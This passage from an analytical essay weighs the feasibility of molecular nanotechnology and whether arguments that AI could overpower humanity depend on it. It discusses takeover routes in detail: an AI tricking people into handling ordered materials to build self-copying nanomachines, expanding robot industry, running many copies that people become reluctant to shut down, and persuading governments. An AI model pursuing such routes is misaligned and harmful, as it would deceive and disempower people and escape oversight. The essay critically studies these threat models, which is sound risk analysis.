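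These examples suggest that exploratory engineering can show what is possible, but not when it will happen. Nobody could have worked out from Tsiolkovsky's calculations whether the first satellite would fly in 1920 or 2020. A margin for error also helps only with problems the designer has thought of. It can cover a part that turns out to be half as strong as expected, but a single unforeseen chemical reaction could stop the whole factory.

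Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* illustrates both the appeal and the weakness of the method. Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, worked out how a factory could power and cool itself, move its parts, and build a copy. He thought engineers of the time could design all of it except the device that makes parts by mechanical chemistry, without which the factory would be useless.

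### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley took up nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*, but in a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he argued that assemblers could never work. To place one atom, he said, an assembler would also have to control all the atoms around that one, and there isn't enough room for that many fingers. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom they were carrying might stick to them. Smalley called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

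In 2003 Drexler complained in an open letter that Smalley was attacking a machine he had never proposed. *Chemical & Engineering News* published the letter and the three that followed, and Baum (2003) introduces the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need fingers to hold individual atoms, because they would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without help.

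Smalley responded to the comparison by pointing out that enzymes work in water and that living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. He argued that a factory that used enzymes would have the same limits, and that one that didn't would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

Drexler answered that his factories contained only computers, conveyors and arms, with no enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. Precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If two molecules still gave the wrong product, an engineer could reposition them, use different molecules or make something else. He expected each step to become as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

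Smalley was not persuaded, and wrote that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He compared it to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler made the stronger case about fingers. Smalley's challenge about the list was much harder to answer, because Drexler could cite calculations but no experiments. Smalley also accused Drexler of endangering public support for nanotechnology with frightening stories about self-copying robots. Drexler accused Smalley of endangering national security, because he thought a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming itself.

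### Shaking, sticking and the official reviews

The physicist Richard Jones, in *The future of nanotechnology*, accepted that Drexler's machines broke no law of physics but thought their supporters underestimated how differently matter behaves at the nanoscale. Random thermal motion would shake the parts so much that engineers would struggle to fit them closely together. Surfaces would also tend to stick together, since a part a million times smaller has a million times as much surface for its volume. Cells rely on both effects. A protein folds because random motion keeps bringing its sticky parts together until they settle into a stable shape. Jones thought engineers should copy these soft machines instead of working against thermal motion and stickiness.

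The formula for a single arm suggests that a stiff enough tool can be accurate despite the heat. Jones's objection is harder to dismiss for a factory with millions of sliding surfaces, because nobody has built even one diamond bearing at this scale.

In 2008 Jones added in *IEEE Spectrum* that the surface of a very small diamond crystal tends to rearrange itself into graphite. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* gave a counterexample, adamantane, which is a ten-carbon piece of diamond covered in hydrogen. It melts at 270 °C and solidifies again without producing any graphite. But adamantane is only a partial answer, because a factory has to remove some of the hydrogen wherever it adds carbon. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of Jones's problems were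 well-known "research challenges, not showstoppers".

At the request of Congress, the US National Research Council considered molecular manufacturing in 2006, in four pages of a longer report on nanotechnology. According to Open Philanthropy, it identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations. But it concluded that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies of real factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended paying for experiments. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, reporting no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy noted that the Royal Society gave the subject only two pages and seemed to have in mind the assemblers of *Engines of Creation* rather than the factories of *Nanosystems*.

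For its own review, Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones and two other scientists. They generally found some form of molecular manufacturing plausible in principle, though Open Philanthropy found no generally accepted proof or refutation of it. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed, while the others expected it to take longer. They thought a close observer would be very unlikely to miss the approach of dangerous abilities, barring a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

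### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Robert Freitas and Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2001 to build Drexler's factory out of diamond. A computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated what became of it, because some writers had suggested that an AI might use such machines to kill people. As titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, describes, the plan had four stages:

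1. Demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond.
2. Assemble complex structures under a program's control.
3. Run huge numbers of tools in parallel.
4. Build a factory that can copy itself.

The group expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

As far as titotal could tell, everything the group published was theoretical. One typical paper simulated a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms, presses the pair onto a diamond surface and pulls away. The pair has to stay on the surface, but the simulated tool tore it off again four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the pair stayed every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips touched.

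Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had started out as a critic, was the only experimenter to join. The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that he had won £1.53 million for five years of work with one postdoctoral researcher and four PhD students, and called the experiments the first in diamond mechanosynthesis.

Moriarty used a probe microscope, which scans a surface with a very sharp tip and can also move atoms. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images. The tip often goes blunt. On silicon, researchers can usually restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Clean diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. The team switched to silicon and flipped pairs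 of atoms back and forth using only mechanical force.

None of the simulations had covered the problem that stopped the work on diamond. Drexler's method is good for judging whether a finished machine could run, but a team building one also needs to see its workpiece and repair its tools.

Supporters' forecasts for molecular manufacturing have been too early. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that Drexler had suggested 2015 as a rough date, and that he himself expected the technology by 2010 at the latest. In 2023 titotal called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all.

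### Eighteen carbon atoms

By then CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, had been working on the problem for six years. Its sister company, the Canadian Bank Note Company, makes currency and passports and hoped for security features that nobody could forge. In 2019 the Government of Canada promised $40 million towards a $220 million project to manufacture products atom by atom on a commercial scale (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*). Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the company's recent papers.

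CBN avoided the problem of the unreliable tip by swapping the roles of tip and workpiece. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the sharp metal tip with a flat-topped silicon probe, which serves as the workpiece. Heating the probe to 1,200 °C cleans it for reuse. Tall molecules standing on the opposite surface act as the tips. Each is a cage like adamantane, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon, three legs that grip the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms at the top capped with an iodine atom. Because the molecules are identical, the team knows exactly what is at the end of each one.

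In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these molecules to build with carbon at four degrees above absolute zero. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to create a reactive site. They then used a higher voltage to knock the iodine off a molecule, lined up the exposed carbon with the site and turned the voltage off. They brought the two together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled away, the bond to the germanium usually broke first, leaving the carbon pair on the silicon. They placed nine pairs, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X, and added pairs on top of others to make chains of four atoms.

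In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. They redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing the germanium with carbon to make a stronger bond, and the new version removed a silicon atom every time.

| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
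| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one of two neighbouring pairs to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These experiments largely answer Smalley's objections. Pushing a molecule against bare silicon gave an unwanted result almost half the time, much as he had warned. But the team fixed this without water or enzymes by changing the site and the tool, as Drexler had said an engineer would. Some reactions are now reliable, though still very few.

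They also partly vindicate the Collaboration's theorists, who two decades earlier had proposed using germanium-and-diamond cages to place carbon pairs. The target surface was silicon, however, and nobody has yet done the same on diamond.

A factory would need far better reliability. At the success rate for single pairs, a sequence of 100 placements would finish without a mistake about once in a thousand tries. Blue and colleagues corrected one kind of error by removing a stray silicon atom, but they had to find it first. Speed is even further from what a factory would need. At Drexler's million atoms per second, one tool would take more than a trillion years to assemble a kilogram of carbon, and CBN's researchers work much more slowly than that, using up one molecule per operation and taking images before and after. The Collaboration's third stage, running huge numbers of tools at once, would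 be a different kind of project from this work with single tools.

The experiments also do not address Jones's objections. At four kelvin, thermal motion moves an arm only about a ninth as far as at room temperature, and the apparatus has no molecular gears or bearings that could stick.

Automation might speed up the handling. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to repair tips and position atoms. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

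### The route through proteins

In a 1981 paper, Drexler had recommended starting with proteins. At the time nobody could reliably predict what shape a chain of amino acids would fold into, but Drexler argued that engineers didn't have to solve this problem for natural proteins, because they could design new ones whose shapes were unusually easy to predict.

Both problems have since become much easier. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many test proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had learned from many thousands of structures that biologists had worked out. David Baker's group at the University of Washington does the reverse, designing proteins to have a chosen shape. Its program RFdiffusion, published in 2023, gradually refines a random cloud of points into a protein backbone, and other software then chooses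 amino acids that should fold into that shape. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

Designed proteins already have practical uses. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine based on a protein particle that Baker's colleagues had designed. That year his group made protein axles and rings that assemble themselves into simple rotors. The rotors have no motor and turn only at random.

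Protein designers have advanced so much faster partly because cells do their manufacturing. A designer can order a piece of DNA, put it into bacteria and have trillions of copies of the protein within days. The bacteria provide the parallel assembly and self-replication that the Collaboration hoped to reach in its third and fourth stages. But the designer is limited to materials that cells can handle, as Smalley pointed out.

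Drexler hoped to use soft machines of this kind to build harder ones, and eventually the diamond factory. Jones also preferred to start with biology, but told Open Philanthropy he was sceptical of the transition from soft machines to hard ones. Protein design has done little to resolve this disagreement, because better-designed proteins are still soft. titotal asked why a wobbly biological arm would hold a tool any better than a microscope under precise computer control.

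## Does the argument that AI could overpower humanity need nanotechnology?

An AI that can only think and send messages depends on people to run its power stations, make its chips and do all other physical work, so it might outwit them and still need them. In the best-known accounts of how AI could overpower humanity, nanotechnology ends this dependence within days. An AI that controlled machines able to copy themselves using air and sunlight would not need miners, electricians or factory workers.

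### From messages to machines

Yudkowsky described this step in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He thought an AI would look for "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale at close to the speed of its own thought. In his example, the AI learns to design proteins, orders materials over the internet, and pays or tricks somebody into handling them. The result is a crude molecular machine that builds a better one, and the process repeats until the AI has molecular manufacturing. He imagined that this would take about a week, which would feel like about 19,000 years to a mind a million times faster than a person's.

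The chapter also gives a more cautious reason to assume that an AI could do almost anything. An AI's designer should make sure it would be safe even with unlimited power, because a design that is safe only while the AI is weak is a bad design. This is a sensible margin of safety even if nanotechnology is impossible, like building a bridge for heavier lorries than anyone expects. But it isn't evidence that an AI will become that powerful.

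In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, Yudkowsky called the final machines "diamondoid bacteria". They would multiply using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everybody at once. He described this as his "lower-bound model", meaning that a powerful enough AI could do at least this much and might well find something better.

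Yudkowsky recalled that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes without planet-sized computers, and said he heard this less after AlphaFold 2. He deserves some credit, because protein folding was the first obstacle in his 2008 scenario and an AI had largely overcome it by 2020 on ordinary hardware. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had already measured, and nobody has similar measurements for nanomachines that haven't been built. A protein's shape is also not enough to predict everything it will do when mixed with other proteins.

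*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology to illustrate how capable a useful AI has to be. Yudkowsky thought that the first people to build a safe AGI would have to use it for some drastic act that stopped everybody else from building an unsafe one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs with nanomachines, though he said that he didn't recommend this and that it slightly overstated the power required. He argued that an AI able to do anything on that scale would be dangerous to run, and that its developers couldn't train it on a million failed attempts. A safe AGI would not need that much power if governments could stop reckless developers with inspections and a treaty, but Yudkowsky didn't think any such milder solution existed.

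### The argument from living cells

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were relying less on Drexler's designs and more on biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double in number in less than a day. Inside each one, ribosomes build whatever proteins the genes specify. Algae are therefore proof that microscopic machines can copy themselves.

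Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that an engineer could do much better than evolution. Evolution can only modify what already exists, and it has trouble with changes that are useful only in combination. Suppose that five genes help an animal only when it has all of them, and that a tenth of the population carries each one. One animal in 100,000 will have the full set, so the genes almost never provide an advantage for natural selection to act on. An engineer can install all five parts at once. They suggest that this is why freely rotating wheels, which are useful and simple, seem to have evolved only three times, always at the scale of molecules.

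Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that protein is a weak material. A protein is a long chain that folds up, and the forces that hold most of the folds in place are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They compare these forces to static cling. As an example of what stronger materials might allow, they cite a 1998 design by Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure tank made of diamond or a similar crystal. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real cells.

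Algae show that self-copying machines are possible, but every known example builds itself out of soft parts in water. Algae don't show whether a hard, dry machine could do the same, which is what Drexler and Jones disagreed about. The comparison with static cling also makes protein sound weaker than it is. Strong bonds hold the chain together, as a footnote in the supplement acknowledges, and the weaker forces let an enzyme flex as it works, so a stiffer enzyme might be less effective.

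Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a calculation by Freitas that airborne machines could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in less than three days. Sunlight would supply enough energy for very fast growth. A layer of diamond a micron thick weighs about 3.5 grams per square metre. If a kilogram takes 100 megajoules to make, and the machines use a fifth of the sunlight that reaches the ground, they could replace the whole layer in under three hours. But no existing machine can turn sunlight and air into more machines.

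The supplement describes nanotechnology as a guess that isn't critical to the book's argument, and the book's takeover story doesn't use it. Yudkowsky and Soares still think a superintelligence would most likely invent something at least as powerful.

### Was it a lower bound?

titotal had ended the investigation of diamond nanofactories by arguing that they would be a poor plan for an AI that wanted to destroy humanity. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, objected that this missed the main question. The post was mostly about how quickly human researchers were getting on, whereas Kokotajlo wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do the job in a few years.

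Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed less than it may seem, mainly over how impressive a self-copying machine could be and how long it would take to create. Kokotajlo guessed there was a 50% chance that AI would produce some extremely powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond. He later admitted that he had made up the 50%, and suspected titotal of doing the same. titotal put the chance that a diamond nanofactory was possible at all between zero and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible in some material.

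A commenter called Muireall pointed out that giving up diamond could also mean giving up the stiffness that Drexler's design relied on. A softer machine would work more like a cell, in which parts drift into place, steps sometimes fail, and other machinery has to handle repair and recycling. Such a machine might be easier to build, but it would lose much of the advantage over biology that made the original alarming. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because people who heard "diamondoid" worried that nobody knew how to build diamond lattices.

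When the post appeared on LessWrong, one critic compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who keeps warning that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The critic granted that it might, but argued that the other passengers should now trust the warning somewhat less. A defender replied that the warning had always been about a clever saboteur on board, and that the boilers were only an example, given because people kept asking how anyone could sink a ship. Others compared the AI to a chess master, who will beat a beginner even if the spectators fail to predict the moves.

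How much doubts about nanotechnology should lower confidence in the argument depends on the other routes to power. Suppose that nanotechnology gives a superintelligence a 50% chance of overpowering humanity, and that all other routes together give it an independent 90% chance. The chance that at least one works is 95%. If new evidence cuts the chance for nanotechnology to 10%, the total falls only to 91%. But if the other routes had only a 20% chance, the same evidence would cut the total from 60% to 28%. The argument's defenders can dismiss doubts about nanotechnology only if they already have good reasons to believe in the other routes.

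The routes aren't really independent, either. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he used nanotechnology as his example because there had been "pretty detailed analysis" of it. If the most analysed example is doubtful, the others deserve more suspicion than before. Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, asked for similar investigations of other ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and said she would be surprised if nanotechnology were the only one to face engineering problems. Kokotajlo thought this was the wrong lesson, because people in the nineteenth century could have predicted many twentieth-century inventions, such as aeroplanes, even though they couldn't have worked out how to build most of them.

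The critics are right to object to the term "lower bound", because it implies that a superintelligence could definitely do at least this much, and nobody knows that. Without that certainty, nanotechnology only illustrates the broader claim that a much smarter mind will find some way to win. The chess analogy supports this claim only if the better player has enough pieces, since no amount of skill can win with a bare king. The defenders are right that a flaw in one plan doesn't make AI safe, but titotal set out to examine only that plan.

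Removing nanotechnology from the argument affects the speed of a takeover more than its probability. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology is why the AI needs only a week and gives no warning. An AI that had to rely on robots, money and human helpers might still win, but it would take longer and more people would have a chance to notice.

### Can thought replace experiment?

The one-week schedule also assumes that the AI could design its machines almost entirely by thinking. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because an AI that employed people in a laboratory would be limited to their pace, and people would have to build an automated laboratory before it could replace them. Simulations can't fully replace experiments, because the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large structures, and good approximations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer.

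Kokotajlo answered that people working for a superintelligence would only have to do the physical work, so they could go much faster than ordinary researchers. He thought a million superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them might finish an automated laboratory in less than a year. titotal questioned whether everyone in that nation would keep the project secret from the rest of the world.

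Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the supplement, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not to a tenth of its length (18 minutes), because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. But they think a clever enough shopper could also shorten that hour. An AI might find the answer in old data, replace one slow test with many quick ones, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. People already plan more when testing is harder. Programmers test their software constantly because tests are easy to run, while the designers of space probes plan for years because they can't easily fix a probe after launch.

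The historical examples are less convincing. The Human Genome Project was supposed to take fifteen years but finished two years early, after better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years. This is a good example of people noticing a bottleneck and removing it, but somebody had to build the better equipment, and the whole project still took thirteen years.

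Yudkowsky and Soares also write that astronomers needed eight years to test Einstein's general theory of relativity on new data, by measuring how the Sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 1919. They argue that the delay hardly mattered, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein published the finished theory in 1915, so the wait was less than four years. It was eight years only if counted from his 1911 calculation, which predicted half the correct amount of bending. He corrected that calculation without any measurement of the bending, which is evidence for their view. However, relativity is an unusually favourable case, because a few equations cover an enormous range of situations. Chemists still need laboratories, although they have known the basic equations of their subject for about a century.

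*For FAI* is an earlier discussion of whether nanotechnology was the best example to lead with. One participant, who designed unusual arrangements of atoms for a living, compared making a nanofactory from a few bottles of chemicals to building with Lego by shaking a large bin while blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares use nearly the same image for the opposite purpose, comparing ordinary chemistry to shaking bags of Lego and molecular manufacturing to picking up each brick by hand. Both comparisons are fair, but an AI with only the bottles of chemicals would have to use ordinary chemistry to make the first tools for molecular manufacturing.

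Some fields need experiments much more than others. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Medicine moves more slowly than a computer checking a proof, because doctors have to wait to see how a treatment affects patients. In September, the drug company Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026) that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The trial's lead investigator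 expected approval to take three to four years if things went well.

Molecular manufacturing is probably somewhere in between. Two molecules react in a tiny fraction of a second, so the experiments are slow mainly because people have to prepare surfaces, repair tips and take images. A machine might do much of this work faster. A hostile AI also wouldn't need a regulator's approval.

Moriarty's unforeseen difficulties with diamond support both sides. According to titotal, theorists miss such problems and only an expert in the field could predict them. An AI that had read everything published about probe microscopes might count as an expert, but it still couldn't know which other problems nobody had encountered yet.

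### A year or two

Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological-anchors forecast, expects these delays to be short. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that within a year or two, a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". In an interview with Wiblin, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said there was a pretty good chance that the world would change as much by 2050 as it has since people were hunter-gatherers, or 10,000 years of progress in 25. According to 80,000 Hours, she thinks people disagree about AI largely because they disagree about how much it will speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing.

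The July essay divides the prediction into two claims. Epoch AI found the first quite plausible, that AI would improve very quickly after it took over AI research. The second, that enough capable AIs could build almost anything within a couple of years, depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which almost nobody has tried to work out. Economists have estimated how much AI might raise economic growth, but nobody could infer from even a hundredfold increase in output whether nanofactories had arrived. Others have pointed out that fruit flies can double in number in days, which Epoch AI considers weak evidence about what AI could build.

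Epoch AI proposes exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. A researcher would define one technology precisely, specify how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long they would need. The essay names only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

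Some people object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI replies that researchers could start by asking whether a billion AIs that only match the best human experts could build nanofactories in a few years. If so, smarter AIs surely could too. If not, the debate could at least focus on which extra abilities would make it possible.

A very crude version of the exercise starts from titotal's guess that Drexler's factories are at least 60 years away at the current pace. It assumes that the true figure is 60, that AI does all the thinking instantly, and that only the laboratory work still takes time. The table shows how long the project would then take.

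| Share of the 60 years spent on laboratory work | Laboratory twice as fast | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 15 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| 90% | 27 years | 5 years | 6 months |

If laboratory work is half the job, Cotra's year or two requires that work to go 15 to 30 times faster than it does now. That isn't absurd, because the field is tiny and AI could run many experiments at once. But the answer ranges from three weeks to 27 years across these cases, all of which assume that the AI's thinking takes no time. A smarter AI helps only if it needs fewer experiments or finds ways to run them faster.

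### Power without nanotechnology

The broader argument that AI could overpower humanity doesn't depend on nanotechnology. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave six premises. Roughly, people will be able to build AI agents that plan and act strategically, they will have strong incentives to do so, and safe agents will be harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Some of these agents will seek power over people, they will gain enough of it to disempower nearly everyone, and this will be a catastrophe. The fifth premise requires AIs to gain that much power, but they could do so with any technology or none. Christiano has described people losing control gradually, as they hand over more decisions to systems they no longer understand.

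Robots are the most obvious substitute for nanofactories. If robots can build more robots and everything robots need, industry can grow exponentially without human workers. Some researchers call this an industrial explosion. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only more factories, they might have doubled their capacity in about two years, and good management by AI could perhaps shorten that to one year.

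Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling a year. If practice made each doubling 20% shorter than the last, it would take less than five years. Binder's solar plants would double much faster, but they supply only energy, and a robot economy also needs mines, chip factories and motors.

Small machines can generally copy themselves faster than large ones, so an industrial explosion might eventually lead to nanotechnology. Ben Snodin, who keeps a database of resources on the risks of advanced nanotechnology, commented under titotal's post that AI would probably develop molecular manufacturing relatively late, though perhaps still soon in calendar time. This reverses the order in Yudkowsky's scenario. An AI that first had to build a vast robot industry would be enormously powerful before it had a nanofactory. Kokotajlo similarly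 said that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or more to develop, they would probably have better ways of taking over.

AI could gain power through large numbers of copies before there were many robots. A training cluster could run tens of thousands of copies, which might do office work, earn money and hire people to do physical work. People could switch off the data centres running the copies, but a company or government that relied on the copies for most of its work might be very reluctant to do that.

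An AI could also gain power by persuading people, without making them unnecessary. Human rulers depend completely on the work of others. When Kokotajlo imagined an obedient nation, titotal asked why an AI that could control people's minds would need nanotechnology. This is a good objection to the nanotechnology scenario, but it isn't very reassuring about AI. The assumption that a nation would obey is the weak point, because although many people fall for simple scams, winning over an entire government and army is much harder, and those who weren't persuaded could fight back.

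An AI might be able to make a weapon with ordinary biotechnology instead of nanomachines, because living things already copy themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that AI could bring, along with bioweapons, drone swarms and inventions nobody has thought of yet. But an AI that killed the people who ran its power stations would soon lose its electricity. A disease could only defeat people, whereas the nanomachines Yudkowsky describes would also do the work those people had done.

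An AI that wanted to do without people would therefore need an enormous number of robots, unless molecular manufacturing turned out to be much easier than it looks. The 80,000 Hours interviewer Luisa Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo also expects the inability to affect the physical world directly to hold back superintelligent AI at some point. Building a robot industry would take years rather than a week, and people could see the mines and factories being built. But they might not want to stop it, because the factories could make them rich.

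## Did these assumptions last because of argument or because of inheritance?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares still included nanotechnology in their case for AI risk, although the technology was far behind its supporters' forecasts and they said the case didn't depend on it. An assumption can last this long because the evidence keeps supporting it, or through community inheritance, where people hold it because it came with their group's founding texts and habits, whatever has happened to the evidence since.

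An inherited belief can still be true, but inheritance makes the number of believers weaker evidence for it. If a hundred people believe something and ninety-seven of them got it from the other three, their agreement should count as closer to three independent opinions than to a hundred.

### From the mailing lists to the laboratories

Many of the personal links are easy to document. Hanson moved to California in 1984 and met Drexler, who showed him an early draft of *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom joined the Extropians list in 1995, where he learned about AI and the idea of copying a mind into a computer. Yudkowsky read a popular book about transhumanism at eleven, and later read a single page of Vinge and decided to spend his life on the singularity.

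The Singularity Institute grew out of a gathering that Drexler's Foresight Institute hosted in May 2000, where Yudkowsky discussed the idea with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. In 2004 the institute recruited Bostrom and Christine Peterson, Foresight's co-founder, as advisers. In 2006 PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who had posted in the same early online discussions, gave it $100,000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

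Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg joined him there. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias from 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts provided the first material for LessWrong in 2009. Bostrom also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. He began *Superintelligence* partly as a summary of a decade's work at the two institutes.

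Texts also moved between these groups. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen told the SL4 list that he had lost his 1996 essay, *Paths to the Singularity*. Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, had kept a copy and posted it. *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) describes an entity slightly more creative than the cleverest engineer, which spreads over the internet's computers and rewrites its own software within a few hours. It then buys control of companies, orders new machine tools and uses them to build nanotechnology. Clemmensen thought even a planner of human ability could take over the machine tools in three weeks at most.

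Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario has nearly the same stages as Clemmensen's and a similar schedule. He may not have taken it from him, since anyone who had read both Vinge and Drexler could have put it together. But the whole story was circulating on the lists by 1996, years before anybody had evidence about how machine learning would develop.

Clemmensen drew the opposite conclusion from it. He thought that trying to design a good superintelligence was futile, because it would choose its own course anyway. He therefore argued that people should build one as soon as possible, since a good one would save lives and a bad one would come regardless. Yudkowsky later kept this view of how events would unfold but rejected the advice.

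The links to AI laboratories are more recent. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's account is good evidence of influence because he was one of the people influenced, but it doesn't show that he or anyone else accepted a particular claim about nanotechnology or the speed of thought.

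Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of work on AI risk, started out sceptical. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, argued in 2012 against giving money to the Singularity Institute, and changed his mind about AI over the next few years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. 80,000 Hours disclosed in a later interview that Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' biggest supporter. These ties could make it awkward to disagree, but they are weak evidence of why people hold their beliefs. Karnofsky changed his mind after years of both public argument and contact with the people he had criticized, so either argument or inheritance could explain the change.

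### How to tell the difference

Four tests can help show whether people hold a claim because of argument or inheritance. If they hold it because of argument, they should be able to derive it from data or basic principles instead of citing a predecessor's conclusion. Their confidence should fall when a mechanism that supported the claim fails. Outsiders who study the question should tend to reach the same view. Newcomers who ask why everyone believes the claim should get a clear answer.

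Each test can mislead. Physicists cite Landauer without rederiving his limit, and outsiders sometimes ignore a good idea for decades. The tests are most useful for comparing the assumptions.

### Fresh derivations and borrowed ones

The headroom assumption does well on the first test because its sources were never transhumanist. Landauer and Bennett worked at IBM, and Lloyd described his ultimate laptop in *Nature*. Forethought could calculate the gap between chips and the Landauer limit in 2025 without relying on the Extropians list. Its estimates of the returns to research came from measurements of algorithms, which Yudkowsky didn't have in 1996.

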